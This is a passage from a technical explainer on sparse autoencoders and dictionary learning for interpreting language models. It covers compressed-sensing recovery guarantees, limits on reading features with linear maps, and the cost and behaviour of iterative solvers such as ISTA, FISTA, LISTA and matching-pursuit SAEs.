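Specialised text also contains more examples of the relevant features. If medical text makes up 1% of a general corpus, a feature that occurs only in medical text is 100 times as frequent in a purely medical corpus. An SAE could therefore get the same number of examples of that feature from a hundredth of the tokens. It may also need fewer atoms, which would reduce computation and storage.

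An existing SAE can be adapted to a new subject instead of training one from scratch. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) starts with a general SAE and a small set of examples of a subject, such as toxic language. It uses these examples to retrieve related text from the model's training data, then fine-tunes the SAE on that text. This saves training only on each additional subject, because the general SAE must be trained first.

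*Resurrecting the Salmon* goes further and concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Its evidence is that the medical SAEs leave little variance unexplained, which is weak support for such a strong claim.

An SAE trained on narrow data will probably miss features that are rare or absent in that data, even when they matter for the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found a similar trade-off in GPT-2 Small, using a test based on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on sentences from the test's own dataset had higher precision, so their positive answers were more often correct. SAEs trained on a general corpus had higher recall at all three dictionary widths tested, so they missed fewer of the cases they should have found.

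## What does compressed sensing guarantee?

Training with less compute makes wide dictionaries practical, but it does not ensure that their atoms match the model's features. *Compressed sensing*, a branch of signal processing, has theorems that give conditions under which they must match. Its original purpose was to reconstruct a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Here the signal is the code $z$, with $m$ entries, and the measurements are the $d$ entries of the activation $x = Dz$. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) use these theorems to support their claim that sparse coding can separate features that a network has mixed linearly.

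The central result assumes a known dictionary, no noise and a code with at most $k$ nonzero entries. In the mid-2000s, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that if the atoms point in suitably random directions and

$$d \ge C\,k \ln(m/k)$$

for some constant $C$, then every such code is the unique solution of

$$\min_z \|z\|_1 \quad \text{with} \quad Dz = x .$$

This method, *basis pursuit*, is nonlinear, so the code of a sum of two activations is generally not the sum of their codes. Algorithms can solve the minimisation efficiently. The number of dimensions needed for recovery grows only logarithmically with the width $m$, so a dictionary can have far more atoms than dimensions, provided few atoms are active at once.

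### Why the condition involves 2k atoms

Two codes $z$ and $z'$ produce the same activation if $D(z - z') = 0$. If each has at most $k$ nonzero entries, their difference has at most $2k$. Every $k$-sparse code can therefore be uniquely recovered only if $D$ maps no nonzero vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries to zero.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, so the requirement is a spark greater than $2k$. Take the earlier dictionary with atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Any two of these atoms are linearly independent, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two are not. For example, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ give the same activation. Checking only pairs of atoms for dependence would miss this, because the difference between the two codes,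 $(0.6, 0.8, -1)$, has three nonzero entries.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary with $d \ge 2k$ has a large enough spark. With 768 dimensions, that allows up to 384 active atoms. But a unique code can still be impossible to find in practice. There are about 10¹⁶³ ways to choose 60 atoms from 12,288, and finding the sparsest code for an arbitrary dictionary is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Checking the spark condition is also NP-hard. A large spark also offers little protection against noise, because atoms can be linearly independent but nearly dependent.

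The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) is stronger. A dictionary has the RIP of order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1 - \delta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, the difference between two $k$-sparse codes can't vanish, so codes are unique. If it is much smaller, different codes also give clearly different activations.

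In 2008 Candès proved that $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$ is enough for L1 minimisation to work even with noise, a result that Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, builds on. If the noise has length at most $\eta$ and the solver allows that much reconstruction error, the recovered code $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\|\hat z - z\|_2 \;\le\; C_0\,\frac{\|z - z_k\|_1}{\sqrt{k}} + C_1 \eta ,$$

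where $z_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. The theorem therefore also covers codes that are only approximately sparse. Small coefficients outside the top $k$ add an error in proportion to their total size.

The logarithm in $k \ln(m/k)$ comes from the number of possible sets of active atoms, which is roughly $(em/k)^k$. The probability that a random dictionary badly distorts lengths on any one set falls exponentially with $d$. For the dictionary to work on all the sets at once, $d$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, and that logarithm is about $k \ln(m/k) + k$.

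### The numbers for a typical dictionary

With $d = 768$, $m = 12{,}288$ and $k = 60$, the expression $k \ln(m/k)$ is about 320. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant $C$, but a common rule of thumb for random dictionaries is $C \approx 2$. That gives about 640 dimensions, fewer than the 768 available, so L1 minimisation should typically recover a code with 60 active atoms.

A guarantee based on coherence is much more restrictive. The *coherence* $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its atoms, and L1 minimisation recovers every $k$-sparse code if

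$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

The proof is short. Any other code that reproduces $x$ has the form $z + h$ with $Dh = 0$. Taking the inner product of $Dh$ with atom $i$ shows that the other entries of $h$ must cancel $h_i$. Each contributes at most $\mu$ times its own size, so $|h_i| \le \mu(\|h\|_1 - |h_i|)$, or

$$|h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,\|h\|_1 .$$

Under the condition on $k$, the absolute values of any $k$ entries of $h$ sum to less than half of $\|h\|_1$. Adding $h$ to $z$ can reduce the L1 norm only on the $k$ active entries of $z$, and the increase on the other entries is larger than this reduction. The original code $z$ therefore has the smallest L1 norm.

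Coherence is easy to compute, unlike the spark or the RIP constant. But a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't make it arbitrarily small. The squared cosine similarities over all ordered pairs of atoms, including each atom with itself, add up to at least $m^2/d$. Removing the $m$ self-similarities and averaging over the remaining $m(m-1)$ pairs gives the *Welch bound*,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}} .$$

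The bound for this dictionary is about 0.035. Even if a dictionary reached this bound, recovery would be guaranteed only for codes with at most 14 active atoms.

The table also gives these quantities for the 128 active latents that Choi and colleagues used at this width and for the worked example with 16.8 million atoms, both from earlier sections.

| *d* | *m* | *k* | *k* ln(*m*/*k*) | With a constant of 2 | Largest *k* by coherence |
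|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12,288 | 60 | 319 | 639 | 14 |
| 768 | 12,288 | 128 | 584 | 1,168 | 14 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 128 | 1,508 | 3,017 | 32 |

At 768 dimensions, the rule of thumb allows about 75 active atoms, so 128 is too many. The much wider dictionary in the last row satisfies the rule because its extra dimensions raise the limit more than its extra atoms lower it.

### Why the two answers differ

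The coherence condition is based on the worst case, in which every active atom interferes as strongly as the most similar pair in the dictionary and all the interference has the same sign. At the Welch bound, 60 active atoms with coefficients of 1 could produce a total interference of $60 \times 0.035 = 2.1$, about twice each coefficient. In a random dictionary, overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel, so the typical interference is only $\sqrt{60/768} \approx 0.28$.

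Random dictionaries do badly on coherence. Among 75 million pairs of random atoms in 768 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.2, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery of only two active atoms. Shi and colleagues note that, for any dictionary, coherence can guarantee recovery of at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ active atoms, while the RIP can guarantee recovery of more. The RIP can do this because it applies to whole sets of atoms instead of pairs.

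At this size, though, Candès's theorem does not cover 60 active atoms either. It requires an RIP constant below 0.414 for sets of 120 atoms. For an ordinary set of 120 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest value of $\|Dz\|_2^2 / \|z\|_2^2$ is already about

$$\big(1 + \sqrt{120/768}\big)^2 \approx 1.95,$$

so $\delta_{120}$ is at least about 0.95. The worst sets do even worse. The case for recovering 60 atoms therefore rests on typical behaviour. L1 minimisation should succeed for most sets of 60 atoms, but none of these theorems rules out failures on particular sets. That may be good enough for interpretability research, unless the features that a model tends to use together happen to form the difficult sets.

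### Reading features with a linear map

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for each sample, whereas an SAE encoder and the model's next layer both start by applying a fixed linear map. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that $x = Dz$, as assumed so far. *Linear accessibility* means that the features can be recovered with a second matrix $B$ of *probe* vectors, with every entry of $B^\top x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entry of $z$.

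They ask how many dimensions are needed if this has to work for every $k$-sparse code with entries between −1 and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, dimensions of order $k^2 \log m$ are enough. The construction uses random atoms as their own probes and makes every overlap smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, so that $k$ active features can't produce a total error above $\varepsilon$. No choice of atoms and probes can do much better, because the required number of dimensions is at least of order

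$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} .$$

The lower bound comes from the matrix $B^\top D$, which has rank at most $d$ and whose off-diagonal entries measure how much each feature disturbs the probes for the others. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with large diagonal entries must also have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every group of about $m/4k$ features, so each group must contain an interfering pair. A result from graph theory then implies that some probe picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from each of $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so the probe's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ when those $k$ features are active together.

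*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recovery for a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constant factors, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two.

The 20,000 is only an illustration, because the formulas describe how the requirements grow and don't determine the actual number at this size. The lower bound holds for $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is about 2.2 in this example. That isn't useful when coefficients lie between −1 and 1, since always answering zero gives an error of at most 1. The upper bound doesn't help much either, because for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the explicit construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

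Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not improve the scaling. If the output is positive exactly when a feature is present, some threshold on the linear score already separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The same argument applies to any activation function that never decreases, including JumpReLU. It doesn't directly cover TopK, because TopK's effective threshold depends on the other latents.

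### Typical inputs need fewer dimensions

The factor of $k^2$ comes from requiring one linear map to work for every combination of features, including those that interfere most. Vompa instead fixes the set of active features, draws the atoms at random and allows a small probability $p$ of failure. Without noise, reading every feature to within $\varepsilon$ then requires only

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{p} .$$

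Like the requirement for nonlinear recovery, this grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. Vompa's result also covers random noise, which uses up part of the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, an estimate based on the same reasoning came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

The constants still favour nonlinear methods. For a million features, of which 100 are active, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, Vompa's bound gives about 15,300 dimensions, while the rule of thumb for L1 minimisation gives about 1,840.

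Suppose that the atoms in the dictionary with 768 dimensions and 12,288 atoms are random, that 60 are active with coefficients of 1, and that a one-pass encoder uses the atoms themselves as probes. Interference on each latent then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so about 450 of the more than 12,000 inactive latents will score above 0.5 by chance. Keeping the 60 highest scores, as TopK does, would find only about 43 of the 60 active latents, although L1 minimisation should typically find them all.

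The model's next layer may face the same limit, which gives some reason to expect models to keep the features they need linearly accessible. But a model can also spread the decoding over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do iterative sparse decoding, though the proof does not show that trained models do so.

Garg and colleagues also show that features can be linearly accessible even when their atoms are highly similar. Suppose every atom contains the same large component plus a small, nearly orthogonal part of its own. The atoms can then have cosine similarities of 0.9, and the coherence condition guarantees recovery of only one active atom. But probes that are insensitive to the shared component can still read all the features. Low coherence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for recovery. For the same reason, the encoder row an SAE uses to read a feature can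 differ from the atom it uses to write that feature, and both can be correct.

### When the dictionary is unknown

These results all assume a known dictionary. For a real model, researchers must learn the dictionary from activations, which can't determine it uniquely, because reordering the atoms along with their latents, or flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The useful question is whether the data determine the dictionary apart from these changes.

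Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine a dictionary uniquely. If the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data are varied enough, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes must have the same atoms, regardless of which algorithm found it.

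When $k = 1$, every activation is a multiple of one atom, so one example of each atom is enough to determine its direction. With larger $k$, activations that use the same $k$ atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. If two sets of $k$ atoms share exactly one atom, their subspaces intersect in a line, which gives that atom's direction.

This argument needs many activations for each set of atoms. In one version of the theorem, $k + 1$ random activations from every possible set are enough, for a total of

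$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k} .$$

With 12,288 atoms and 60 active, the theorem's guarantee holds only for datasets of at least about 10¹⁶⁵ activations, which is more than researchers could collect. Nobody has shown that so many are necessary, but the theorem doesn't cover smaller datasets.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem also requires exact reconstruction. Garfinkle and Hillar extended it to bounded noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the atoms grows at most in proportion to it. Their version needs as few as $m$ sets of atoms to appear, rather than every set. For example, the atoms can be arranged in a circle and the sets can be all runs of $k$ consecutive atoms. But it needs more examples of each set, so the total number of examples rises to about 10¹⁶⁹.

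The analysis also covers dictionaries of the wrong width. A dictionary with fewer than $m$ atoms can't fit the data closely enough. If it has more than $m$, the theorem guarantees recovery of only some of the true atoms. In the circular arrangement with $k = 60$, each extra atom can remove the guarantee for up to 59 true atoms, so almost no guarantee is left when the dictionary is less than 2% too wide. This is a serious limitation for language models, because nobody knows how many features they have.

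### Finding the right dictionary

Uniqueness doesn't provide a way to find the dictionary. Dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, as is sparse inference with a known dictionary. But these results concern the worst case, and particular methods provably work when the atoms and codes are favourable enough.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that the usual objective, squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, has with high probability a local minimum close to the true dictionary. This holds even if the data are noisy and include some outliers that are not sparse combinations of atoms. The main condition is that the absolute overlaps of any atom with any $k$ others add up to at most 1/4. If every overlap were as small as the Welch bound allows, this would permit 7 active atoms in the 768-dimensional example. The number of activations needed is of order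 $d\,m^3$, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, more than 35,000 times the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. The theorem also does not show that training will reach this local minimum rather than another.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analysed an algorithm that does reach the true dictionary from a good starting point. Each round has four steps:

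1. Find a code for every activation by L1 minimisation with the current dictionary.
2. Set small coefficients to zero.
3. Recompute the dictionary by least squares from these codes.
4. Scale every atom back to length 1.

If each atom in the starting dictionary is within $1/(2592k^2)$ of the true one, or about 10⁻⁷ for $k = 60$, the bound on the error at least halves in every round. The algorithm needs on the order of $m^2 \log m$ activations, about 1.4 billion in the example, which is realistic. But it also requires the number of active atoms to be below the order of $d^{1/6}$, which is 3 for 768 dimensions and unrealistically low. With the explicit constants in the proof, even one active atom would require more than 2.5 billion dimensions. Constants like these usually reflect the method of proof more than the algorithm, so they don't show that alternating minimisation fails at realistic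 sizes.

Other algorithms can supply the starting dictionary by finding groups of activations that share an atom and using each group to estimate that atom. Combining one of them with alternating minimisation gives a complete method with a proof, but it requires even stricter sparsity, with at most on the order of $d^{1/9}$ active atoms. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) concludes that alternating minimisation appears to break down when the number of active atoms exceeds the order of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 in the example if constants are ignored. No one had yet explained why random starting points work in practice.

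The table compares the guarantees for an unknown dictionary with 768 dimensions and 12,288 atoms. The last two rows omit constants, and the sample counts in the first two rows are for $k = 60$.

| Source | Guarantee | Largest *k* | Activations | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Only one dictionary fits | 384 | 10¹⁶⁵ | No |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Every dictionary that fits is close to the true one | 384 | 10¹⁶⁹ | Yes, if bounded |
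| Gribonval and colleagues | The objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary | 7 | 10¹⁵ | Yes, and outliers |
| Agarwal and colleagues | An algorithm converges from a close start | 3 | 10⁹ | No |

Few guarantees for dictionary learning both allow noise and come with an efficient algorithm. Gribonval and colleagues compared eleven guarantees, including their own. Four allow noise, and only one of those, for a clustering method by Arora and colleagues, has an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time. It limits the number of active atoms to order $1/(\mu \log d)$, which is about 4 in the example even if $\mu$ is at the Welch bound, its lowest possible value.

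These theorems mostly concern per-sample inference, so they don't carry over to SAEs. Theory for SAEs is more recent and gives mixed results. Shi and colleagues summarise two papers from 2025. In one, Chen and colleagues prove that one SAE variant recovers features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. In the other, Cui and colleagues work out the optimal SAE exactly in certain settings and find that it recovers the true features only when these are extremely sparse.

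## How do iterative solvers find a sparse code, and what do they cost?

Most guarantees in compressed sensing concern the solution of an L1 minimisation, which no formula gives directly. Solvers approach it in steps, each time comparing the activation with the current reconstruction and adjusting the code. One step usually takes at least as much computation as a pass through an SAE encoder, and a single code can need dozens to thousands of steps.

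### ISTA

The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA) minimises $\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$ for a fixed dictionary by repeating

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\lambda/2L}\Big(z^{(t)} + \tfrac{1}{L}\, D^\top \big(x - D z^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

The product $D^\top(x - Dz)$ compares the reconstruction error with every atom. $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, and dividing by it keeps the step from overshooting. The *soft threshold* $S_\theta(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \theta, 0)$ moves each coefficient towards zero by $\theta$ and sets those with magnitude below $\theta$ to zero. If the code must be nonnegative, the soft threshold becomes a ReLU with a bias of $-\theta$.

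For latent $i$ with atom $a_i$, the comparison with the error equals

$$a_i^\top x - \sum_j (a_i^\top a_j)\, z_j .$$

A one-pass encoder with tied weights computes only the first term. The sum subtracts what the atoms already in the code, including atom $i$, explain. As one atom's coefficient grows, the evidence for every overlapping atom shrinks, so one atom can account for evidence that at first seemed to support another.

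The earlier dictionary with atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ shows how this works. Let $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, for which the best code is $(0, 0, 0.9)$. Here $L = 2$, so the step size is 0.5 and the threshold 0.05. ISTA starts from zero and produces these codes:

| Steps | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.540 |
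| 41 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.850 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.889 |

After one step, the three atoms reconstruct most of the activation. In each of the next 40 steps, the third coefficient rises by 0.01, while the first falls by about 0.006 and the second by about 0.008. Because the third atom equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, these changes barely affect the reconstruction. The only gain is a lower L1 penalty, and the L1 norm falls by just 0.004 per step, so ISTA needs 46 steps to remove two wrong latents.

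### FISTA and the number of steps

FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. It applies the same update to a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change:

$$y^{(t)} = z^{(t)} + \frac{s_t - 1}{s_{t+1}}\big(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4 s_t^2}}{2}, \qquad s_1 = 1 .$$

This takes almost no extra computation. Write $F$ for the objective and $z^*$ for the best code. After $t$ steps, ISTA and FISTA guarantee, respectively,

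$$F(z^{(t)}) - F(z^*) \le \frac{L\,\|z^{(0)} - z^*\|_2^2}{t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(z^{(t)}) - F(z^*) \le \frac{4L\,\|z^{(0)} - z^*\|_2^2}{(t+1)^2} .$$

Ten times the accuracy therefore takes ten times as many steps with ISTA but only about three times as many with FISTA.

Both bounds get worse as the dictionary gets wider. The eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ add up to $m$ and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so $L$ is at least $m/d$. For 12,288 random atoms in 768 dimensions, $L$ is about 25. If the best code has 60 nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1, the bounds guarantee that the objective exceeds its minimum by at most 1% of the activation's squared length after 2,500 steps of ISTA or 99 of FISTA. For 16.8 million random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and 128 such coefficients, the same accuracy takes 422,500 steps of ISTA or 1,299 of FISTA.

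These are worst-case numbers, and solvers often finish sooner. In the example with three atoms, the remaining error halves at every step once the two wrong latents reach zero. But Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that no algorithm can guarantee such geometric convergence for every sparse coding problem.

### LISTA

In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed fixing the number of ISTA steps in advance and training them like the layers of a neural network. Their *learned ISTA* (LISTA) computes

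$$z^{(t+1)} = S_\theta\big(W_x\, x + W_z\, z^{(t)}\big) .$$

LISTA is identical to ISTA when $W_x = D^\top / L$, $W_z = I - D^\top D / L$ and $\theta = \lambda/2L$. Training adjusts the matrices and thresholds so that a few layers come close to the codes that a full solver finds for the same kind of data. LISTA is faster than ISTA on typical inputs but loses ISTA's guarantee for arbitrary ones.

An SAE encoder is LISTA with a single layer. If the starting code $z^{(0)}$ is a learned constant, $W_z z^{(0)}$ is also a constant and acts as the encoder's bias. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives this equivalence and notes that LISTA learns from target codes, while an SAE needs none because it minimises the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty directly.

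The choice of activation function corresponds to the choice of penalty. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows this by taking one ISTA-type step from zero. When the code must be non-negative, an L1 penalty gives a ReLU with a threshold, a penalty on the number of active latents gives JumpReLU, and a limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK. If negative coefficients are allowed, the same limit keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

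This derivation uses a step size of 1, which is too large for a wide dictionary. With 16 atoms per dimension, $L$ is at least 16, so ISTA would use a step of at most 1/16. The oversized step explains why the tied encoder in the earlier example produced a reconstruction twice as long as the activation. An SAE's trained weights and biases have to compensate for the iterations it omits.

### Matching pursuit

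Greedy solvers add one atom at a time. *Matching pursuit*, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, starts with the activation as the residual and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the inner product of the residual with every atom.
2. Select the atom with the largest inner product, and add that number to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.

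For $x = (2.2, 1.6)$ and the same three atoms, the inner products are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. Matching pursuit therefore selects the third atom with a coefficient of 2.6, which leaves a residual of $(0.64, -0.48)$. It then selects the first atom with a coefficient of 0.64. After two steps the code is $(0.64, 0, 2.6)$, and the residual $(0, -0.48)$ is still not zero.

*Orthogonal matching pursuit* chooses the same two atoms but recomputes all the selected coefficients by least squares after each choice. Solving

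$$c_1 (1, 0) + c_3 (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

gives $c_3 = 2$ and $c_1 = 1$, so the code $(1, 0, 2)$ reproduces the activation exactly. The third atom's first coefficient, 2.6, was too large because it included part of the first atom's contribution. Refitting corrects this.

The spark of this dictionary implies that a code with two active atoms is not unique, and $(2.2, 1.6, 0)$ also fits exactly. L1 minimisation selects $(1, 0, 2)$ because its L1 norm is 3, compared with 3.8 for $(2.2, 1.6, 0)$. If the activation came from the first two atoms, both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit would give the wrong answer.

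Plain matching pursuit can also reconstruct the input exactly if it takes a third step and can use negative coefficients. That step selects the second atom with coefficient −0.48, which gives the code $(0.64, -0.48, 2.6)$. If the true code is $(1, 0, 2)$, the second feature is absent from the input, and the algorithm includes it only to cancel an earlier error.

Each step of matching pursuit reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the new coefficient, here from 7.4 to 0.64 to 0.23, so the reconstruction never gets worse. How quickly it improves depends on the dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2007 proof that the error can fall exponentially, and that the solver can find the right atoms, even if some atoms are very similar. This requires the similar atoms to form small groups, with little overlap between groups.

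### The cost of a step

One encoder pass takes 2*dm* FLOP. An ISTA step needs two products of that size, one to compute the reconstruction and one to compare the error with the atoms. Once the code is sparse, software can skip most of the reconstruction product. Matching pursuit needs only the comparison, because it updates the residual by subtracting a single atom.

| Method | FLOP per step | Encoder passes per step | Numbers to store for 16.8 million atoms |
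|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA or FISTA | 4*dm* | 2 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Matching pursuit | 2*dm* | 1 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2*dm* and a small refit | about 1 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Matching pursuit with stored inner products | 2*m* | 1/*d* | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| LISTA layer with a full matrix $W_z$ | 2*m*² | *m*/*d* | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

In the worked example, with *d* = 4,096 and 40 billion tokens, one encoder pass over all the tokens takes 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Selecting 128 atoms per token by matching pursuit would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Running 100 steps of FISTA would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴, around 1,700 times as much as running the 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. Refitting in orthogonal matching pursuit adds little arithmetic, but it requires solving a separate small system of equations for each activation, which is awkward to do on a GPU.

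For narrow dictionaries, a well-known shortcut is to compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms once and store them in the matrix $D^\top D$. When matching pursuit selects atom $j$ with coefficient $c$, the score of every other atom $i$ falls by $c\,a_i^\top a_j$, so one column of the matrix is enough to update the scores without the residual. After an initial encoder pass, each of the 128 steps takes 2*m* FLOP, and the complete code takes about 1.03 encoder passes instead of 128.

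The matrix of inner products between atoms has $m^2$ entries. At two bytes each, it takes 0.3 GB for 12,288 atoms and 34 GB for 131,072, which still fits on a large GPU. For $2^{24}$ atoms, it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes 563 TB, the combined memory of about 7,000 GPUs with 80 GB each. Computing a column only when the solver needs it avoids the storage, but each column takes $2dm$ FLOP, so this saves no computation for a single activation. During training, every update of the dictionary also changes the inner products, so stored values become outdated.

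LISTA's matrix $W_z$ has the same size, but later versions avoid learning it. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) mentions one that learns only step sizes and another that learns only step sizes and thresholds. A LISTA layer can also keep the form of an ISTA step, with a trained $d \times m$ matrix in place of $D^\top$. Each extra layer then takes 4*dm* FLOP, about as much computation as two encoder passes.

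### Better codes from an existing dictionary

An iterative solver's compute requirements are most manageable when researchers already have a dictionary and want codes for only a few activations. In *inference-time optimisation*, for example, a solver replaces a trained SAE's encoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described doing this with *gradient pursuit* in a 2024 progress update. Gradient pursuit selects atoms greedily, like orthogonal matching pursuit, but takes a gradient step on the selected coefficients instead of refitting them exactly.

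O'Neill and colleagues tested inference-time optimisation on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods were given the true dictionary, optimising the codes starting from the SAE's output achieved the highest MCC of the methods compared. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, optimising the codes on the SAE's dictionary gave about the same MCC as the SAE encoder. Sparse coding, which also used iterative inference during training, scored more than 10% higher. A solver seems to help little if the atoms are wrong, although the problem was tiny and they did not test a greedy solver, which might have done better.

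They also trained a dictionary of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 100 gradient steps per batch to find the codes. By the count in the table, that is about 200 encoder passes per activation. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.070 with about 19 active latents, compared with 0.061 and 36 for a ReLU SAE. Their method used fewer latents but had higher error, so neither is clearly better. The count of 19 also depends on a cut-off of 10⁻⁵, below which they ignored coefficients because none were exactly zero. ISTA's soft threshold would have produced true zeros.

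In automated tests, the latents of the two methods were about equally interpretable, with a median F1 score near 0.6. This does not support the worry that a stronger solver would extract meaningless features, but it also gives researchers little reason to run 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the result partly to an implementation they had not optimised for this scale.

### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

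Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into the SAE. Their MP-SAE encodes an activation by running several matching-pursuit steps with the decoder's atoms, so it needs no separate encoder matrix, and training adjusts the atoms through all those steps. Each step selects an atom by a linear comparison with the residual, but the residual depends on earlier selections, so the full encoder can find features that no single linear projection of the activation would reveal.

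Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on the final layers of four vision models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Each dictionary had 25 atoms per dimension and trained for 50 passes over ImageNet, or about 17 billion activations for DINOv2. At similar sparsity, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs on all four models. They trained only one SAE per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between random seeds.

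The MP-SAE's dictionary contained more pairs of similar atoms than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it used together on one activation overlapped less. This is because matching pursuit subtracts each selected atom's contribution, leaving a residual perpendicular to that atom, so a near-copy scores low in the next step. A TopK encoder scores both atoms against the original activation and often selects both.

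Researchers can also change the number of active latents after training. Each extra step lowered the MP-SAE's reconstruction error. A TopK SAE got worse when it used more latents than in training, and a ReLU SAE stopped improving. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the MP-SAE gained this flexibility only late in training.

The most surprising result is from CLIP's shared space for images and text, where many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both, while most latents of the standard SAEs responded only to images or only to text. Costa and colleagues trained these SAEs with five active latents on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. They propose that the solver's first steps remove what is specific to images or text and leave a residual with the shared content. They did not test this, for example by checking which latents the solver selected first.

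A synthetic test suggested that MP-SAEs might also prevent absorption. In the data, some parent features had child features that could be active only when their parent was. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parents' directions into the children's atoms. The MP-SAE recovered all the features when those at the same level of the hierarchy had cosine similarities of 0 or 0.3, but not 0.9. However, the test had only 20 features in 20 dimensions, so it involved no superposition.

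### Mixed results on language models

In *training matching pursuit saes on llms*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens. Without a limit on the number of steps, training could easily take more than 100 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Limits of 300 and 400 steps cut this to around 24 hours. The number of steps affects training time more than the number of active latents does, because some activations need many steps before the residual is small enough, and the rest of their batch has to wait for them. A version that always took exactly 85 steps trained more than three times faster than the variable-step version and reconstructed slightly better.

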